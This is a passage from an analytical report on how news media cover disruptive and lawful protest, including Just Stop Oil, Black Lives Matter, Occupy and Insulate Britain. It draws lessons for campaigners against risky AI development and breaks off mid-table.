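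Gardham counted excerpts, not articles, so the figure doesn't mean that 97% of articles left out the message. A long report could contain thirty coded excerpts and one good paragraph about carbon emissions. General remarks about the environment were also more common than specific claims. Because the sample included the lawful strike, disruption can't fully explain the figure. The *Telegraph* covered even that event partly as a law-and-order story, with complaints that it was taking police away from serious crime.

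Scientific explanation made up less than 1% of all the excerpts, including those from press releases. Journalists may be only partly to blame if the groups' own material gave them so little science to use. The *Guardian* and the BBC accounted for 42% of the excerpts about who was responsible for the problem, compared with 7% for the *Telegraph* and the *Mail*. Those who assigned responsibility usually named the government and very rarely corporations. This is discouraging for Stop AI, whose organisers want people to notice how companies behave.

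Protesters have little control over a story once a confrontation begins, as one incident shows. On 17 October 2019, commuters at Canning Town station dragged Extinction Rebellion activists off the roof of a train and beat and kicked them on the platform. Gardham found that all four outlets mentioned the arrest of protesters rather than of their attackers, and that the climate message barely appeared.

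Scheuch, Ortiz and colleagues (2024), in *The power of protest in the media*, compared tactics more directly. They collected seven months of British news about climate actions from before and after January 2023, when Extinction Rebellion announced that it would stop disrupting the public while Just Stop Oil continued. Conservative publications covered the actions less favourably and less accurately than others did. Both kinds of publication generally treated legal actions more favourably than illegal ones, as the paradigm predicts.

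But legal actions also received more coverage. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that only disruption gets into the news, although the legal actions may have been larger, and size alone attracts reporters. Actions aimed at industry drew more coverage than those aimed at other targets, so protesters outside an AI company are choosing a kind of target that seems to attract reporters. Actions aimed at the public drew more favourable coverage than the rest, which is surprising, since one might expect journalists to side with delayed commuters.

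In Germany, the contrast between tactics was sharper. Bruns (2024), in *The Framing of Disruptive and Non-Disruptive Climate Protests*, summarised a conference talk in which Helena Rauxloh compared news about Fridays for Future with news about Letzte Generation ("Last Generation"), known for gluing its members to roads. Rauxloh found that the keywords accompanying each group formed three clusters, covering global climate justice, extremism and legal matters. Coverage of Fridays for Future fell mostly between climate justice and extremism, and coverage of Letzte Generation mostly between extremism and legal matters. Coverage of Letzte Generation was also angrier and sometimes more toxic. Even moderate outlets wrote about Letzte Generation much as far-right outlets wrote about Fridays for Future.

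Keywords are a crude measure, and an article containing the word "extremism" may be denying the charge. Still, these results are close to what a second-level study would look for. The coverage associated two groups with similar aims with different attributes, and it associated the group that blocked roads with legal matters. The word "extremism" also appeared in coverage of the lawful group.

The American figures come from Media Matters, a progressive advocacy group that monitors conservative media and wants more coverage of climate change. *National news' scant coverage of climate protests largely overlooked the scientific urgency* covers 14 months from the end of May 2022, during which protesters threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. ABC, CBS and NBC together broadcast seven segments about climate protest, none of which mentioned scientific warnings about the climate. CNN and MSNBC broadcast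 36, of which seven did. The group's totals for the five largest newspapers are inconsistent, but they indicate that somewhat under half of the stories mentioned such warnings.

Looking for "scientific warnings" is a strict test of whether a report gives context, because a presenter could explain that the activists wanted an end to new oil drilling and still fail it. But Media Matters searched only for items with "climate" near a word such as "protest". The sample would therefore have missed a report about vandals throwing soup that never mentioned the climate, so the true share of reports with any context may be lower.

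Fox News broadcast 144 segments about climate protest, more than three times as many as the other five networks combined. Eight of the segments mentioned climate change to deny or play down the danger, and hosts routinely mocked the activists. So disruption got the subject onto American television mainly through the network least likely to explain it sympathetically. For AI campaigners, the number of stories after a blockade is a poor measure of success unless they also check which outlets ran them.

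### Where the pattern breaks down

Gruber reviewed 52 studies of the paradigm and found that 32 supported it, 12 supported it in part and eight contradicted it. The findings differ partly because researchers define the paradigm differently. Some count disparaging details, others ask whether a story is about the event or the issue, and others judge its tone. Nor have they agreed how much of this a newspaper must contain to count as following the paradigm. In one comparison of American coverage of the Iraq War protests, negative stories contained an average of 3.3 marginalising details and positive stories contained two.

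The clearest case is the "Day Without Immigrants", a set of very large and peaceful marches across the United States on 1 May 2006. McLeod examined 33 articles and nine letters in the *Los Angeles Times* and found little sign of the paradigm. The reporters described the marches as a celebration and quoted many marchers. Another team studied coverage in the same city and concluded that the paradigm was still powerful, because the coverage contained so little about the marchers' legislative goals. McLeod had also noticed that no article explained the immigration dispute in detail, but he gave this less weight.

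Both readings make sense if tone and substance are treated separately, as they are in second-level agenda-setting. Coverage of the marchers was favourable in tone but included few substantive attributes. AI protesters who behave impeccably could likewise get a warm story about concerned citizens that never mentions RSI.

Reports of disorder do not always leave out the issues, either. In 2010, British students protested against higher tuition fees, and some damaged property. Cammaerts (2013), in *The mediation of insurrectionary symbolic damage*, analysed the coverage in four newspapers and found the usual complaint that spectacle crowds out debate "only partially true". Cammaerts (2011) had written in an earlier summary of the research, *Both right and left-wing media gave a platform to the more militant*, that the violence had not obscured the issues and that quarrels among the students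 did more harm. However, tuition fees were already a national political argument, so reporters and readers knew what the students wanted. Protesters against RSI cannot count on that familiarity. The point about quarrels may apply to them more directly, because PauseAI and Stop AI have fallen out publicly.

Trends in coverage differ between places. Lee found that Hong Kong newspapers became somewhat less negative about protest between 2001 and 2012, and suggested that protest had come to seem normal in a city whose government lacked legitimacy. In the United States, *Mainstream protest reporting in the Contemporary Media Environment* (2021) found no such change in five large newspapers from 1998 to 2017, although coverage varied with the type and location of the protest.

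At first glance, TikTok reverses the protest paradigm. Jiang, Jin and Deng (2022), in *Short Video Uprising*, used image-recognition software to classify 8,173 TikTok videos posted under Black Lives Matter and protest hashtags in 2020. Only 7.9% showed a riot, 1.3% a spectacle and 0.8% a confrontation with police, while 45.4% were classified as debate.

However, the software counted a video as debate if a face stayed large and steady on the screen for several seconds, whatever the person said. A close-up of someone insulting the protesters would have qualified. Jiang and colleagues had no sample of news videos, but they cite an earlier study of protest images in news shared online, in which 64% showed a spectacle and 42% a debate. If the two are comparable, TikTok had far less spectacle but hardly any more debate. Videos in the debate category also received fewer views than the others, although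 people shared them slightly more. A hunger striker who explains his reasons in daily phone videos therefore can't count on many people watching them.

The ordinary newspaper stories that reach social media may also be milder than the rest. Harlow and Brown (2021), in *Protest News and Facebook Engagement*, found more frames that delegitimise protesters in the stories newspapers did not post to social media than in those they did. For some causes, Facebook users engaged more with articles that treated the protesters as legitimate. Researchers who read only the print edition could therefore overstate the hostility a typical online reader sees.

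Teresa (2022), in *Effects of Mass Media Framing of Protest Movements*, pooled studies of media framing and protest and reported an average correlation of 0.35, a moderate effect, but an average can't show which aspects of a protest readers take in. In an overview titled *A New Protest Paradigm*, Harlow and Brown (2023) complained that scholars keep testing where the paradigm applies instead of developing a fuller theory of why some protests get respectful treatment and others don't.

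### Compared with what?

All these studies describe protests that got into the news. Gruber notes that researchers have compared police records and permits with newspaper reports and found that the large majority of demonstrations receive no mainstream coverage. A protest is more likely to be covered if it is large, involves conflict, takes place somewhere central or concerns an issue already in the news. In the spring of 2024, monitors counted 553 protests on American campuses in about two weeks, and according to Scientific American's *Here's Why the News Didn't Tell You What Protesters Really Wanted*, most people saw coverage of only a small fraction of them.

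This selection could produce much of the paradigm even if every reporter describes the scene fairly. If editors send reporters mainly to protests where they expect arrests, most protest stories will be about arrests.

It also changes the choice campaigners face. An unreported lawful march conveys no attributes of AI risk to newspaper readers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a quiet vigil outside an AI company has a 5% chance of getting one 600-word story, half of it about the danger. That yields an average of 600 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 15 words about the danger. If a blockade gets ten stories of the same length, and only 3% of the words are about the danger (Gardham's figure), it yields 6,000 × 0.03 = 180 words, twelve times as many. The vigil would do better only if its chance of getting a story rose above 60%. A large march may have that chance, and Scheuch and colleagues found that legal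 actions received more coverage, so it isn't safe to assume that lawful protest goes unreported.

Whether the 180 words about the danger help the cause depends on how the other 5,820 affect readers. If people mainly need to hear of the danger, the total matters most, and the blockade does better. If they absorb whatever the stories stressed, the proportion matters more, and most of what they read was about arrests. An unreported vigil wastes the protesters' time, but it can't make anyone think worse of the cause. A fair test of disruption would therefore compare people who read about a blockade with people who read about a lawful protest and with people who read about no protest.

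## What did Just Stop Oil's disruptions get people to notice?

Just Stop Oil's disruptions mostly got people to notice the group itself. The small British climate group was widely known within about 18 months of its launch, but few people in a 2023 survey could say what it was asking for. News about its issue, licences for new oil and gas, multiplied that year. The protests may have helped, but announcements by the government and the opposition explain much of the increase.

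### The demand and the plan to get noticed

Just Stop Oil started in 2022. Its main demand was that the British government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Despite the group's name, the demand did not cover wells already in production.

Just Stop Oil first tried to cut off the fuel supply. Waging Nonviolence's *The method behind Just Stop Oil's madness* draws on interviews with 12 members, one of whom recalled a plan for some 3,000 people to hold 12 oil terminals for three weeks, so that petrol would run short and ministers would have to respond. Members did occupy depots, and a senior figure in the group thought the actions went brilliantly, except that "nobody reported it". Another member spent 36 hours locked to an oil tanker without result, but after her best friend threw soup at a Van Gogh, the group was in the news for months.

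On 14 October 2022, Phoebe Plummer and another young member threw tomato soup at *Sunflowers* in London's National Gallery and glued themselves to the wall. Just Stop Oil's *Why art?* explains that the group chose this target because it had blocked roads in London for 14 days, had got no further than "page eight or nine" of the national newspapers, and wanted something that would take the media by surprise. In a video that Fortune (2022) quoted, Plummer also said the group needed media attention to get people talking.

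The group expected people to dislike this. Plummer's partner in the gallery argued in Huck's *Just Stop Oil don't need you to like them* that people can hate the messenger and still absorb the message. In second-level agenda-setting terms, the negative tone would attach to the protesters, while the substance, no new oil and gas, would become part of how people thought about the issue. Researchers have since checked this prediction about what people will know after reading the coverage.

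### Unrest, crime and tennis

Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, searched British print media for mentions of Just Stop Oil from March 2022, when the group announced itself, to March 2025, when it said it would end its disruptive protests. Mentions rose steeply in October 2022, when members threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, and again in July 2023, when members disrupted Wimbledon, the Ashes and the BBC Proms. Over the three years, the group got considerably more attention than Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or Extinction Rebellion.

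Extinction Rebellion had given up disrupting the public by April 2023, when it held a march in London called "the Big One". The march drew at least a hundred times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest, but Just Stop Oil got more coverage that month. According to The Conversation, neither the BBC nor Channel 4 mentioned the march on the Saturday evening news. Just Stop Oil's greater coverage seems to conflict with the finding by Scheuch and colleagues that legal climate actions drew more coverage than illegal ones, although they compared kinds of action and Berglund and colleagues compared organisations.

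So the group was right about how to get into the newspapers, but the coverage was mostly about disorder. Factiva, the database that Berglund and colleagues searched, labels articles by subject, largely using an algorithm. The most common label for articles about the group was civil unrest, followed by crime and legal action. Domestic politics was also common, but those articles were largely about how to deal with the protests. The label "climate change" was only slightly more common than "tennis".

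About 14% of the articles mentioned oil and gas licences, which is a rough measure of how often they reported the group's demand. The figure could be too low, because a search for "licences" would miss descriptions of the demand that don't use the word. Hooper's *Eco-mob 'spurred on by Labour oil pledge'*, in the *Daily Mail*, has a sentence like this, which quite accurately describes the group's main demand as stopping all new fossil fuel projects. The figure could also be too high, since an article may mention licences without telling readers that the protesters object to them.

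Hooper's article also calls the protesters "eco-zealots", a term that appeared in 792 of the *Mail*'s 2,506 articles about the group, or 32%, and in 1,353 articles across the British press between March 2023 and March 2025. Reporters and headline writers used it in their own voice as another word for "climate activists", and were doing so well before the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, used it in June 2023. Carbon Brief's *Record opposition to climate action by UK's right-leaning newspapers in 2023* (2024) counted 56 editorials that attacked climate activists in 2023, 43 of them aimed at Just Stop Oil, up from the previous record of 25 in 2022.

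The *Mail*, at least, seems to have judged Just Stop Oil's tactics by its cause, whereas the protest paradigm would attribute this hostility to the radical tactics themselves. Berglund and colleagues draw a comparison with opponents of London's Ultra Low Emission Zone, which charges drivers of more polluting vehicles. In the same period, these opponents were cutting down the zone's cameras with electric saws. Sawing down a camera is at least as illegal as sitting in a road, but the *Mail* called them "activists" or "vigilantes", and profiled one as a "masked maverick" and father of two.

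Other newspapers were less hostile. The *Guardian* printed sympathetic columns and at least three pieces by members of the group, and nearly all the insults it printed were quotations from politicians or *Mail* headlines. But the *Guardian* also provides the clearest evidence that the demand received less and less attention.

### How the demand dropped out

Nineteen of the 27 *Guardian* articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil in April 2022 stated its demand clearly. In June 2023, two of 34 did. Most of the later articles were about measures to suppress the protests, the group's links to a Labour donor, or how an England cricketer had removed an activist from the field.

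Berglund and colleagues also coded 60 randomly chosen articles from all publications in the same two months to see whom reporters quoted. The great majority of articles quoted activists in April 2022, but that share had roughly halved by June 2023. Fewer articles quoted the police, which is unexpected under the protest paradigm, but many more quoted politicians, members of the public and businesses that the protests had affected. The quotes from the public and businesses were overwhelmingly negative.

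Some of this change probably came from the tactics. A blockade of an oil depot annoys a few lorry drivers, whereas a protest at a cricket match annoys thousands of people. One member in the Waging Nonviolence article thought that confrontation between the public and the protesters made the news, and that 50 people sitting on oil tankers didn't provide it. The disruption that got the group into the newspapers therefore also gave reporters critics to quote.

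The change could have other explanations. In a group's first month, reporters have to tell readers who it is and what it wants, but after a year they may assume readers already know. June 2023 was also the middle of a political row over North Sea oil, which gave politicians a reason to talk about the group. Two months of coverage aren't enough to separate these causes, or to show when the change happened or whether it lasted.

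### What the public knew

In late July 2023, Berglund and colleagues asked 250 people recruited through the research website Prolific whether they had heard of Just Stop Oil and what it was demanding. Most (83%) had heard of it, but only 17 people (7%) gave a reasonably accurate account of its demand.

Berglund and colleagues make clear that the sample was not representative of the British public, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for the country. Still, if knowledge of the demand were widespread, only a very unusual sample would fail to show it.

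The scoring was fairly strict. To pass, people had to say that the group opposed *new* oil or fossil fuel production. Someone who answered that it wanted to stop all fossil fuel use immediately would have failed, despite having noticed that the protests were about fossil fuels. The survey therefore shows that people missed the specific policy, but they may still have remembered more than the soup-throwing.

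The mistake was easy to make because both the group's name and politicians' statements were misleading. On 1 June the energy secretary, Grant Shapps, claimed that an end to new licences could shut down production "overnight". Dunne (2023) pointed out in *Factcheck* that a new licence takes 28 years on average to yield any oil or gas. Even the Labour leader, Keir Starmer, whose own policy was to end new licences, wrote that August that groups like Just Stop Oil wanted "to simply turn off the taps in the North Sea", which he called contemptible (The Independent).

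A more important limitation is that the survey questions were about the group, not the issue. Someone could have followed the argument over North Sea oil closely without connecting it to the protesters who interrupted the tennis. Campaigners should be quite happy with that outcome, but it would count as a failure in the survey. Polls on the policy offer a partial check. YouGov asked people several times between May 2023 and February 2025 whether they supported a ban on new licences, and the share who answered "don't know" stayed between 22% and 29%. So the publicity doesn't seem to have given many more people an opinion on the policy.

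### Twelve times as many articles about licences

The number of British newspaper articles mentioning licences together with oil or gas rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August. Mentions of Just Stop Oil rose alongside them, and the two continued to rise and fall together in the following months. In 2023 the licence articles often came slightly later than the articles about the group, as we would expect if the protests were drawing attention to the issue. Berglund and colleagues compare this to the way Insulate Britain, an earlier group that blocked roads, increased coverage of home insulation.

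Although 14% is a small share, it could still amount to many articles. Five national newspapers alone printed at least 7,700 articles that mentioned the group. If about 14% of those also mentioned licences, that would be more than 1,000.

Some of the coverage reached people who would otherwise have read little about the climate. In July 2023, 427 articles in the sports category mentioned climate change, compared with an average of 157 for the years 2021 to 2024. That was the highest number in five years, followed by June and August. An article counted if it used a phrase like "climate change protesters", so many may have contained nothing about the climate itself. But one in the *Mail*, headlined "Lineker defends the eco-clowns", quoted the football presenter Gary Lineker saying that our future existence was probably more important than a slight disruption to sport.

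In the months when Just Stop Oil was mentioned extremely often, Berglund and colleagues found no corresponding increase in articles about licences. Coverage had shifted to the group itself, and they conclude that negative coverage of it "drowned out" factual coverage. October 2022 was probably one of these months. A lack of licensing news can't have been the reason then, because the government opened a new licensing round that month, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Who is Just Stop Oil* (2022) noted.

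This looks like one object crowding out another, but the evidence is weaker than "drowned out" implies, because licence coverage failed to rise with coverage of the group but didn't necessarily fall. The soup protest may have added thousands of stories about soup without reducing the usual number about licences. For campaigners, that would mean the most spectacular protests failed to help the issue, rather than harmed it.

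### Did the protests cause the increase?

Berglund and colleagues say the association doesn't show causation, though they think it is unlikely to be pure coincidence. The paper discloses that Davis, who did the media analysis, and Finnerty have both belonged to other climate groups that use civil disobedience. The dates of the main political announcements help test whether the association is causal.

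Labour's policy is older than Just Stop Oil. In 2021 Starmer promised a "hard-edged timetable" for ending oil and gas exploration, according to Dunne. He went further at Davos in January 2023, saying a Labour government would allow no new oil and gas investment (Reuters, *Davos 2023-Starmer says no new UK oil and gas investment*, 2023). On 28 May 2023 the *Sunday Times* reported on its front page that Labour would block all new North Sea developments. Within days, right-leaning newspapers had published at least ten editorials against the plan. This coverage alone would have increased the number of articles about licences.

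The August peak has an even simpler explanation. On 31 July, Sunak confirmed that the government would grant hundreds of new licences, which would have made news without any protests. The timing of the announcement also casts doubt on the time lag. There were many protests at sporting events in July, and because the announcement came on the last day of the month, much of the licence coverage was bound to fall in August. In monthly figures, this looks the same as protest followed by attention to the issue.

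Influence could also have run the other way. Shapps called Labour's pledge a "Just Stop Oil plan", and on 7 June Sunak told reporters that "eco-zealots" appeared to be writing Starmer's energy policy. An article quoting either man on the pledge would mention both licences and the group, even without a protest that week. Newspapers had another reason to connect Labour with Just Stop Oil, because the green energy entrepreneur Dale Vince had given money to both. The *Sun*, its Sunday edition and the *Mail* published 16 editorials about him in 2023, according to Carbon Brief. In July, new licences led members of the group to protest by spraying orange paint on the energy department's headquarters, as HuffPost UK's *Grant Shapps Mocked For 'Invoicing' Labour* describes.

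The group can still reasonably claim some of the credit. Starmer had made similar promises before, and in March 2023, two months after he spoke at Davos, licences were getting little coverage. By June the Conservatives had a notorious group to tie him to. Shapps told Parliament that Labour had an "energy surrender plan sponsored by Just Stop Oil", which City AM's *Shapps* reported. That accusation is more newsworthy than a disagreement about licensing rounds. The Conservatives would surely have attacked the pledge anyway, since trade unions and Scottish business leaders were already doing so. Most likely, the politicians started the argument and the group's notoriety made it bigger. Nobody can tell from monthly totals how much bigger. Daily counts of licence stories after each protest, in weeks without any licensing news, would be a much better test.

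The group also didn't choose how the extra articles covered licences. The government's press release of 31 July, *Hundreds of new North Sea oil and gas licences* (2023), presents the licences as a way to protect jobs and reduce Britain's dependence on hostile states, and doesn't mention Just Stop Oil. At the end of May, 40% of adults supported Labour's pledge and 22% opposed it. By July, opponents of a ban outnumbered supporters. Most of the shift was among 2019 Conservative voters, and Berglund and colleagues attribute it to the government's arguments about energy independence, because most people didn't know what the protesters were demanding. By February 2025, supporters outnumbered opponents again.

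The 1,304 articles are therefore evidence of success at the first level of agenda-setting. At the second level, the government had at least as much influence as the protesters, and it wanted people to associate licences with security rather than with floods and famine.

Just Stop Oil eventually got the policy it wanted. Labour won power and kept its pledge to ban new licences, and in March 2025 the group said it had achieved its demand. But Labour had floated the idea before the group existed, so the ban doesn't show how much the protests contributed.

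### Climate change was already familiar

Just Stop Oil didn't have to tell people what climate change was. In a representative YouGov poll of 2,069 British adults in July 2023, which the University of Bristol publicised, 82% considered it very or fairly important. Even if an article covered only a delayed tennis match, a reader who saw the words "climate activists" could work out much of the protesters' reasoning. But Berglund and colleagues found that the group had limited success in raising awareness of climate change, because awareness was already very high.

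AI protesters can rely less than Just Stop Oil could on what readers already know. A reader who sees "AI protesters" might think they are worried about jobs or about companies copying artists' work. If the article doesn't explain the danger, she has little knowledge of her own to fill the gap. Even a brief explanation may teach her something she had never heard before, which articles about the climate rarely did. Leaving out the explanation therefore probably hurts AI campaigners more than it hurt Just Stop Oil, and including it may help them more.

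Just Stop Oil also had the advantage of demanding one concrete policy. Ministers announce on a particular day whether they will grant licences, and the two main parties took opposite sides, so reporters had reasons to return to the subject apart from the protests. They could also state the demand in half a sentence. Even so, only 17 out of 250 people could repeat it. A ban on RSI takes longer to state, because a reporter has to explain what RSI is first. Many AI campaigners also want the public to understand why the technology is dangerous, which is harder to convey than a policy. Politicians recast "no new licences" as "turn off the taps", so somebody will probably recast a ban on RSI as a ban on AI.

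## When has protest drawn attention to the substance of an issue?

The best-documented case is Black Lives Matter (BLM), the American movement against racism and police violence. During its protests, far more people looked up ideas such as "systemic racism", and some of that interest lasted for months. American newspapers wrote much more about income inequality during the Occupy Wall Street protests of 2011. British newspapers wrote more about home insulation after a small group blocked motorways to demand it. But protest isn't the only possible cause of any of these changes.

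### Black Lives Matter and its vocabulary

In *Black Lives Matter protests shift public discourse*, Dunivin, Yan and colleagues (2022) tracked 41 terms connected with the movement. They took the terms from activists' statements, sociological theory and their own observation of BLM events, and sorted them into eight groups, such as victims' names, slogans, policies and historical figures. They mainly measured Google search volume, which they compared with public records of protests from 2014 to 2020. They also used Twitter posts, Wikipedia page visits and stories from 271 national news outlets.

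During major protests, searches for "Black Lives Matter" were often ten or more times as common as in the preceding week or so. To check whether people were searching for more than the movement's name, Dunivin and colleagues gave each day a score, √(Σvᵢvⱼ), summing over every pair of terms, where vᵢ and vⱼ are the pair's search volumes that day. The score is high when many terms are popular on the same day. Its four largest jumps came in late 2014, after grand juries declined to indict the officers who killed Michael Brown and Eric Garner; in July 2016, after police killed Alton Sterling and Philando Castile; in August 2017, after a white nationalist rally in Charlottesville; and in 2020, after a police officer murdered George Floyd. School terms and holidays also affect these searches, but a model that accounted for them could not explain the jumps.

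People's searches changed over the years. During the protests of 2014 and 2015, people searched more for victims' names and slogans, but not for policies. In 2017 they looked up white supremacy instead of victims. In 2020 searches for nearly every group of terms rose more than ever before, and people looked up "prison abolition" and "redlining", the practice of denying mortgages in black neighbourhoods.

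Dunivin and colleagues then compared Wikipedia visits from August to December 2020 with the same months of 2019. The page on Black Lives Matter had about 10 times as many daily visits, "systemic racism" 5.5 times and "prison abolition" 1.6 times, according to the University of Washington's *How Black Lives Matter protests sparked interest can lead to change* (2022). Visits to the pages on slavery and Martin Luther King rose little, and visits to the one on prison reform fell. A general rise in curiosity about race should have increased visits to those pages too, so people were looking up the movement's own ideas.

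It is less certain that the increase lasted than that it occurred. A presidential election and new protests that autumn, including those over the police shooting of Jacob Blake in Kenosha, make it hard to tell how much of the increase remained from the earlier protests. The data also stop at the end of the year.

A search also doesn't imply agreement, since someone might look up "systemic racism" because a television guest has just called it nonsense. On Twitter, at least, #BlackLivesMatter was ten or more times as common as each of the three main opposing hashtags. But none of these measures shows what people would tell a friend about racism, which is closer to what researchers asked about candidates in Pamplona.

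### The killings and the videos

Dunivin and colleagues write that they did not try to establish a causal link, although their title suggests one. The obvious alternative is that the killings led to both the protests and the searches.

Killings alone can't explain the jumps, because they happen all the time. Ziems and Yang (2021), in *To Protect and To Serve?*, used a database of 8,169 named people killed by American police between January 2013 and early September 2020, or nearly three a day. Many of these deaths pass without much notice, as *Waves of Attention to Racial Injustice on Social Media* points out, so something else has to make a particular death famous.

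Video is a more serious rival explanation. Dunivin and colleagues observe that the protests with the largest effect on vocabulary often followed widely circulated videos of police violence. The videos could have led some people to protest and others to search Google, without either group influencing the other. Protest and attention can also increase each other, since attention to one protest brings more people to the next.

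Video doesn't so easily explain which words people looked up. A viewer would not learn the word "redlining" from film of an officer kneeling on George Floyd's neck, so somebody had to make the connection. Eric Garner's death in 2014 was also filmed, and Dunivin and colleagues note how alike the two deaths look, yet only Floyd's led large numbers of people to look up policies. In the years between, activists had repeatedly connected individual deaths to a wider account of racism, which supports the view that the movement contributed. However, some of this vocabulary was spreading before the movement existed. Interest in mass incarceration, for example, was already growing in about 2005.

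Protesters may not have taught people the words directly, either. *From colorblind to systemic racism* examines American universities' statements from the summer of 2020 and treats the murder itself as the trigger for their change in language. A student could have searched for "systemic racism" after reading an email from the university's president. The protesters would deserve some credit if the president was responding to them, but search data can't show whether that was the case.

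A better test would compare places where local protests differed in size, sometimes for accidental reasons such as rain, since people everywhere could watch the same video. Newer research described in PsyPost's *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short term conservative backlash* concludes that the 2020 protests did change attitudes to racial inequality, after an initial conservative backlash. This makes it more plausible that the protests had an effect separate from the video's, though the research concerns attitudes and votes, not vocabulary.

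### How reporters described less famous deaths

Ziems and Yang studied news reports instead of searches, so their results concern the first step, from protesters to journalists. They collected about 82,000 articles on about 7,700 police killings and wrote a program to find the attributes in each article. It recorded the victim's race when a matching adjective or noun was applied to that person, so it would count "a white man" but not "a white car". It recorded the victim as unarmed when a form of the word "unarmed" appeared. It classed an article as "systemic" if a sentence mentioned other police shootings or described the problem as national or global. In a check against 50 articles coded by hand, about a third of the program's detections of race were wrong.

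One study left out all articles about 15 notorious killings and calculated, for each day, the share of the remaining articles with each attribute. It then compared these shares with estimates of how many people were protesting nationwide from January 2017 to December 2020. This design is sensible because it tests whether protest about one death changes how reporters describe another.

The correlations with protest volume were positive but tiny, at 0.098 for race, 0.088 for systemic coverage and 0.073 for "unarmed". They were statistically significant because the data cover about 1,400 days, but protest volume accounted for less than 1% of the daily variation in each attribute. The choice of outlet mattered far more, with liberal outlets mentioning the victim's race in 43% of their articles and conservative outlets in 21%.

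Ziems and Yang also ran Granger tests, which check whether adding the past values of one series improves a prediction of another based on its own past values. Protest volume helped predict mentions of race with one previous day of data (p = 0.02) and with two (p = 0.04). It helped predict "unarmed" only with two days (p = 0.002). For systemic coverage, the attribute closest to BLM's own analysis, the results fell just short of significance (p = 0.08 and 0.06). None of the tests in the opposite direction, from coverage to protest, was significant.

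Running six tests makes it more likely that at least one result is significant by chance. With a stricter threshold to allow for this, only the two-day result for "unarmed" would remain significant. "Unarmed" is also the attribute for which the killings are most likely to have driven both the protests and the coverage. When Ziems and Yang tested the effect of a notorious killing separately, it significantly increased mentions of "unarmed" in articles about other deaths, but not mentions of race or systemic problems. A shocking death on Sunday could bring crowds out on Monday and make reporters more careful on Tuesday to say whether a victim had a weapon. The Granger test would then show that protest came first, even if no reporter had paid attention to the crowds.

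### Occupy Wall Street and inequality

On 17 September 2011, about a thousand people gathered and pitched tents in Zuccotti Park in New York to protest inequality, bank bailouts and the influence of money on politics. Similar camps soon appeared in other cities. In four large American newspapers, the phrase "income inequality" appeared between 8 and 15 times a month from June to September, 44 times in October and 52 times in November (Common Dreams, 2012). The Week's *A linguistic success for Occupy Wall Street, and more* reports a broader count of print, web and broadcast news, which rose from 91 in the week before the protests to about 500 a week.

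*The Rise of Inequality* (Gaby and Caren, 2016) examined 7,024 articles about inequality in eight newspapers from before, during and after the Occupy protests. Gaby and Caren concluded that Occupy increased coverage of inequality and also changed what it was about, with more attention to the middle class and the minimum wage. The attributes of the object therefore changed as well as its salience. They call this a "discursive eruption", in which a radical movement sets off coverage but can't control the content once other people join the discussion. Few of the protesters had come to New York because of the minimum wage, but think tanks and politicians could discuss it.

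Coverage of the Occupy protests themselves was less encouraging, because it shifted from economic grievances to conflict with the authorities. Gottlieb (2015), in *Protest News Framing Cycle*, counted passages about each in 265 *New York Times* reports and editorials that mentioned Occupy. From the third week until the end of October, articles mainly about economics outnumbered those mainly about conflict by almost two to one. In November, as cities prepared to clear the camps, conflict became the main focus. The Pew Research Center found the same shift across American news. The protests took up 10% of all coverage in mid-October, when stories about them largely concerned income inequality, and 13% in mid-November, when the stories were mostly about confrontations.

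Arrests brought coverage of both the conflict and the economic issues, but mainly of the conflict. Gottlieb found that the weekly number of arrests had a correlation of 0.62 with the number of articles about conflict and 0.32 with the number about economics. He covered 148 weeks, most of which had few arrests and few articles, so both correlations partly reflect the concentration of arrests and articles in the same autumn. Editorials focused more on the protesters' cause. Of the 33 that he could classify, 27 were mainly about economics.

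The economic crisis alone is a poor explanation for the one-month jump in mentions of inequality, because the crisis had begun three years earlier and mentions were low and fairly steady throughout the summer of 2011. It probably does explain why the protest caught on. Yağcı found that more Occupy protests took place where inequality was higher and the recession deeper. In a boom, the same camp might have received only local coverage, focused on the camp itself.

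The increase faded, though perhaps not completely. Mentions in the four newspapers fell to 16 by March 2012, barely above the old range. ZNetwork's *Inequality After Occupy* reports a count that stayed about 30% to 50% higher for a year after the peak, then climbed to over 2,000 in December 2013, well above anything in 2011. By then fast-food workers were striking for higher pay, and President Obama gave a major speech on inequality that month. Occupy may have contributed to both, but the later peak is weak evidence of its influence.

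There is also little sign that Occupy changed public opinion. *The Cultural Impacts of Social Movements* (Amenta and Polletta, 2019) cites research by the political scientist Larry Bartels as evidence that it did not. The paper adds that a movement can make an issue more prominent without changing opinions about it, as agenda-setting theory would predict.

### Insulate Britain

Insulate Britain began blocking motorways on 13 September 2021. Impakter reported that the group wanted the government to pay to insulate all social housing by 2025 and to produce, within four months, a binding plan to insulate every home by 2030. Mentions of "insulation" in British newspapers doubled in the months after the protests began, according to a count by the psychologist Colin Davis, who later worked on the study of Just Stop Oil. He presents the count in the Cabot Institute's *Just Stop Oil* (2022).

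Davis searched for "insulation" rather than "insulate" so that Insulate Britain's name would not inflate the figure. An article about angry drivers would still count if it included one sentence on what the group wanted. Even one such sentence is useful to campaigners, and most articles about Just Stop Oil did not mention licences at all. Insulate Britain's name also helped, because a reporter could hardly mention the group without giving some idea of its demand.

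The count does not control for other possible causes of the increase. Newspapers write about keeping houses warm every autumn, gas prices were rising steeply, and the United Nations held a climate conference in Glasgow that November. Counting "boiler" or "heat pump" over the same months would have been a useful check, because if those words had doubled too, the blockades would probably not be the reason for the increase.

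Energy bills had become a more important issue by early 2022, when millions of households were facing an increase of £693 a year and the Confederation of British Industry had joined charities in calling for a national insulation programme, according to The London Economic. That May, the *Daily Express* complained that the government could have insulated two million homes for the cost of a tax break for oil companies. The New Statesman's *Daily Express stunned to learn that insulating households could lower energy bills* (2022) teased the newspaper for apparently forgetting about Insulate Britain. The newspaper may have adopted the group's message without crediting it, or it may just have been responding to gas prices.

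The Climate Emergency Fund, which gave Insulate Britain seed money, says in *Great Britain dedicates 1 billion pounds to home insulation* that the protests quickly put insulation at the top of political debate. Insulate Britain itself, however, announced in February 2022 that it had failed.

### What might have made the difference

The table compares the three movements on five features that could help protesters get their analysis across.

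| Feature | Black Lives Matter | Occupy Wall Street | Insulate Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 15 to 26 million people in June 2020 | Camps in many cities | A small group |
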